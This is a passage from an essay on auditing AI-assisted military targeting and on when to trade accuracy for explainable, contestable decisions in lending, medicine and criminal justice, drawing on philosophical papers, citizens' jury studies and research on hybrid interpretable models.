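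These checks would probably have caught the Minab error, since the school had a website and a playground visible from above. They would be less reliable for a clinic that has no website and looks like a warehouse. An enemy could also post false information online to make a base look like a school.

The checks will also raise false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 planned targets are now civilian buildings, and the software flags 80% of these and 10% of the genuine military sites. It would correctly flag 4 civilian buildings and wrongly flag about 100 military sites. Reviewing these roughly 104 warnings at half an hour each would take ten people a little over five hours, which is a small delay for an army that chooses when to attack. But if the reviewers get used to dismissing warnings, they may dismiss a correct one. The fifth civilian building would get no warning, and analysts might look at it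 less carefully because the software had passed it.

That last risk is serious, because Central Command's staff reportedly trusted Maven to find stale data even when it lacked these features. The command could test for it by secretly adding known errors to practice target lists and counting how many the software and the analysts each catch. It could publish the results without naming any real target. Lewis argues that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the answer. He also argues that militaries rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm.

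Maven still can't correct the official target database. If it flags a school, an analyst can take the building off that day's list, but someone must also change the database entry. Otherwise the next planner will get the same wrong label, as Central Command did seven years after the analyst's note.

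## When is it right to give up accuracy for a decision people can challenge?

Suppose a bank is choosing between two models for scoring 100,000 applicants. The opaque model gets 8% of them wrong, and applicants get 5% of its errors corrected, so 7.6% of decisions stay wrong. The explainable model gets 10% wrong, but applicants can see enough to get 30% of its errors corrected, which leaves 7.0%. With the less accurate model, 600 fewer people end up with a wrong decision.

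### The break-even correction rate

If a model's error rate is *e* and people get a share *c* of its errors corrected, the share of decisions that stay wrong is *e*(1 − *c*). The two systems leave the same share wrong when 10% × (1 − *c*) = 7.6%, which gives *c* = 24%. The explainable model leaves fewer errors only if people get more than 24% of its errors corrected. A wider accuracy gap raises this break-even rate.

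| Explainable model's error rate | Accuracy gap | Break-even correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | None | 5% |
| 9% | 1 point | 16% |
| 10% | 2 points | 24% |
| 13% | 5 points | 42% |

These rates are high compared with those in real appeals. If unappealed Medicare Advantage denials would have been overturned half as often as appealed ones, appeals reversed only about 21% of the denials that would have been overturned if every denial had been appealed. Nobody has measured whether switching to an interpretable model raises a lender's correction rate from 5% to close to 30%.

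The bank might also raise the 5% correction rate while keeping its opaque model, by sending every refused applicant the records it used and giving its reviewers the power to reverse decisions. Aisha could have found the old car loan this way. If this raised the correction rate to 20%, only 6.4% of decisions would stay wrong, and the explainable model would need a correction rate above 36% to do better. So before giving up any accuracy, a bank should work out how many more errors people would catch with an explainable model than by seeing their own files.

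### What the sum leaves out

Reviewers sometimes reverse correct decisions. The explainable model makes 90,000 correct decisions, but its advantage over the opaque system is only 600. That advantage disappears if its reviewers reverse 600 more correct decisions than the opaque system's reviewers do, or about one in every 150 that the explainable model makes.

A late correction also undoes less harm than a prompt one. Suppose each error causes one unit of harm and each correction undoes a share *s* of it. The explainable system then leaves 10,000 − 3,000*s* units and the opaque system leaves 8,000 − 400*s*, so the explainable system does better only if corrections undo more than about 77% of the harm on average. If the bank reopens Aisha's file while the house is still for sale, she loses a few days, but if it takes three months, she may get a mortgage offer for a house that someone else has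 bought. For a patient who has died after a wrong diagnosis, or a shopkeeper killed in a mistaken strike, *s* is zero, and an explanation could have saved them only by helping someone catch the error beforehand.

Appeals take work too. If 60% of appeals succeed, and every successful appeal deserves to, applicants have to file 5,000 appeals under the explainable system and about 670 under the opaque one. That is roughly seven extra appeals for each lasting error avoided. People without the time or help to appeal would bear more of the remaining errors.

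On the other hand, the calculation treats each error as separate, although one successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects many people. If fixing such faults cut the explainable model's error rate from 10% to 9% by the following year, and people still got 30% of its errors corrected, only 6.3% of decisions would stay wrong.

### The case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not demand explanations at the expense of accuracy, because doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. These treatments are justified by evidence that they help. Relying on plausible explanations has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much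 breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

London therefore called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which researchers had shown it to be accurate. He also wanted researchers to compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards.

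People who favour interpretable models often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. London argues that the network was right about who would die under the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. That seems correct, but someone has to notice the asthma pattern to see that the predictions don't show who needs care, and they are more likely to notice it in a model they can read.

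Critics of a right to explanation also worry that it would hold machines to a higher standard than people, and Huang and Grote cite a 2019 paper by Zerilli and co-authors for this concern. London likewise points out that a doctor's judgment can rest on associations that nobody else can inspect. Still, one reason to ask more of a widely used model is that it repeats a mistake for every applicant who fits the pattern, while a loan officer with a strange prejudice affects only the files on his own desk.

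London's argument works best where people can check the outcomes. A hospital can follow up patients the model classified as healthy, but a bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. Good trial results also justify only the model's general use, so they don't help someone whose own record is wrong.

Medical uses also differ from one another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

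### The case for explanation, even at a cost

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation because they need one for what she calls informed self-advocacy.

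Vredenburgh means a group of abilities by this. People should be able to represent their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. She thinks these abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. For example, a teacher can't opt out of the school district's evaluation, and someone who needs credit can't opt out of lending rules.

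This interest can support a right only if three conditions hold. The interest must be important, widespread and under threat. The right must protect it better than the alternatives would. And the burdens the right imposes must be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

Vredenburgh applies the argument to any institution whose fairness depends on informed self-advocacy, including one staffed entirely by humans, so the charge of a double standard mostly doesn't apply to her. She also identifies a benefit missing from the break-even sum. It makes sense to spend years working towards a qualification or a house only if you can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes corrected. That confidence also benefits people who never receive a wrong decision.

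Lost accuracy is relevant to the third condition. In the opening example, the explainable model makes 2,000 more initial errors, and some of the people affected would never get theirs corrected. They could ask why they should live with an error so that everyone else gets clearer decisions. Vredenburgh considers the burden that explanations impose tolerable, but that must depend on how many people are left with uncorrected errors and what happens to them.

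Her proposal may not require much loss of accuracy. She asks for explanations based on an institution's rules, and for causal explanations of how decisions come about across the whole population, with free experts to provide them. An expert might be able to explain some opaque models in these ways without replacing them.

### Doubts about a right to an explanation

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. An explanation may, for instance, leave out the context of a decision or miss the factor that made the difference. Taylor recommends judging automated decision-making by its outcomes instead.

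The break-even calculation is one way to do that, since it counts only the errors that explanations help people correct. But someone has to collect the outcomes. A bank that counts defaults but never checks whether its refusals were correct could score well on this test while repeating the kind of error made in Aisha's case for years.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further and argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider three versions of the right, which are a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public rules need reasons citizens can accept, and a right to an explanation of a whole decision system. They think each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an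 unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

Aisha's case partly supports them, because a copy of her file would have helped her more than an explanation of the model. Their claim that the other cases are rare is harder to accept, because when organisations withhold their reasons, hardly anyone can count the errors those reasons would have revealed. In Houston, the teachers could not test their scores, so nobody knows how many were wrong.

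Opaque systems may be objectionable regardless of what explanations achieve. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that automated systems sometimes violate this duty. A bank could then wrong Aisha by the way it decided, even if its decision was correct. This would count against an opaque model, but we would still have to weigh it against the harm a less accurate model would do to people.

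### Settling the choice without moral values

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that people can sometimes choose between accuracy and interpretability without making a moral judgment. They say a trade-off exists only if we can't have both and neither option is clearly better.

The first condition fails when an interpretable model is as accurate as the opaque one. Grote and Buchholz accept that this happens mainly with structured data whose features mean something to people. A bank can check by building both models and comparing their accuracy on its own applicants.

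The second fails when one aim clearly matters more than the other. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists are far from understanding how proteins fold, so for now they want the most accurate predictions possible, which they can treat as hypotheses and check by experiment. Researchers might later extract a simpler model from the opaque one.

That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to lending or criminal justice. A biologist can discover a wrong prediction in the laboratory, and the prediction isn't about a person with a stake in the result. If a bank finds a real two-point gap in accuracy, someone has to decide whether a better chance of correction is worth 2,000 more initial errors, and that is partly a moral question. Grote and Buchholz accept that some trade-offs may not have the kind of solution they propose. They also leave out foundation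 models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because it is unclear how to define accuracy for them.

They also raise the possibility that a person working with an interpretable model might be more accurate than a stronger opaque model. They are cautious about this, and the experiments on human reviewers give little reason for confidence. But Grote and Buchholz point out that many participants in such experiments were not experts, lacked proper incentives and had never used the model before. Staff who had worked with a scorecard for a year might do better.

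### What the public chose

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put the choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use they chose between three systems:

- System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert.
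- System B gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as an expert.
- System C gave no explanation but was more accurate than an expert.

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors chose accuracy in health care because it could save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They also saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis, since doctors don't usually explain one now. In recruitment they cared less about accuracy because they didn't think there was always one best person for a job. In criminal justice they worried about biased data and doubted that AI could handle such a complicated task alone.

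The irreversibility of errors can't fully explain this pattern. A wrong decision in criminal justice can also do lasting damage, yet the most accurate system came last there. Jurors seem to have asked whether the data and the task allowed a right answer at all. That question is sensible because extra accuracy helps little if a system learns from biased records.

Many jurors wanted explanations to give people recourse, meaning a way to do better next time, for example by improving a job application. Others wanted people to be able to challenge unfair decisions. The three systems differed in accuracy and explanation, so the votes don't show what jurors would have thought of an opaque system with a strong right of appeal.

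The study's design may have widened the difference between health care and the other scenarios. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who had had strokes. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. The sample was also small, at 36 people. In recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B.

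*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 set of survey experiments, reached a similar overall result. Participants used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability for five uses of AI. They were told that more accurate AI is often less explainable, so they were choosing within a trade-off that doesn't always exist. Both studies took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and attitudes may have changed since.

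### Finance adds a third demand

A bank weighing accuracy against explainability also has to obey the law. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in finance, including managers, developers and staff with internal oversight roles. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain the ranking.

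The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as minimum requirements for considering a system. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding then determined whether people would use the system and could defend it. Cost and speed limited what was practical. Evite and colleagues call accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding a trilemma.

The law can rule out an opaque model before anyone compares error rates. Two interviewees at one bank said that European banking authorities don't allow black-box models in decision-making. By contrast, an interviewee described a bank in Asia that used an opaque model with unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to its app. The bank expanded its credit card base by 40% while keeping risk within its limits.

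Explanations that satisfy a regulator may not help an applicant. One interviewee said that explainability was mostly for the regulator. Another had to translate SHAP charts into simpler categories because a business team couldn't understand them. If a bank's own staff need that help, a refused customer given the same chart is unlikely to find the error in it.

The sample was small and mostly European, and Evite and colleagues could not verify what people told them. They also interviewed people who build, use and oversee these systems, who may value a defensible decision more than one that is easy to overturn.

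### Readable rules for some people and a black box for others

A hybrid model is a compromise between the two kinds. It uses readable rules for some cases and passes the rest to an opaque model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example built from the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, which predicts who will reoffend:

1. If the person has no earlier crimes and is 30 or older, predict that they won't reoffend.
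2. Otherwise, if they have more than five earlier crimes and are aged 24 to 30, predict that they will.
3. Otherwise, if they have one to three earlier crimes and are 30 or older, predict that they won't.
4. Send everyone else to a random forest.

A developer can decide how many people the rules should cover, from everyone, which makes the model fully interpretable, to nobody, which makes it a black box. In between, the developer can use rules where they work well and keep the forest's accuracy elsewhere.

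The compromise treats people unequally, because under these rules nobody younger than 24 gets a readable decision. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure such disparities by calculating the share of each group that the rules cover and subtracting the lowest share from the highest. If the rules covered 70% of older defendants and 30% of younger ones, the disparity would be 40 percentage points.

They tested four ways of building hybrid models on the COMPAS records and two larger datasets about income and employment. The share of people covered by the rules differed widely by age, gender and race, particularly when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people overall. In several cases the gap was close to 100 percentage points, so the rules covered almost all of one group and almost none of another. With one method, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American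 defendants than of other groups.

Whether a person gets a readable rule also depends partly on chance, since one hybrid model may give them a rule while another of similar accuracy sends them to the black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues score this disagreement from 0, when all the models treat the person alike, to 1, when they split evenly. The scores were highest for the same mixed models that had the largest disparities.

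To reduce the group disparity, the researchers changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed by more than 5 points between groups in the training data. Disparities on new cases fell sharply, while accuracy changed little and the lists of rules grew only slightly longer. The models' predictions often became fairer too, but the change did not make the treatment of individuals any less arbitrary.

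Even with equal coverage across groups, a hybrid model could give most of its readable decisions to people with little reason to contest them, because coverage includes every readable decision, whatever the outcome. In the example, two of the three rules predict that someone won't reoffend, which few defendants would want to contest. A bank that wanted applicants to be able to challenge its refusals would need to measure coverage among the applicants it refused.
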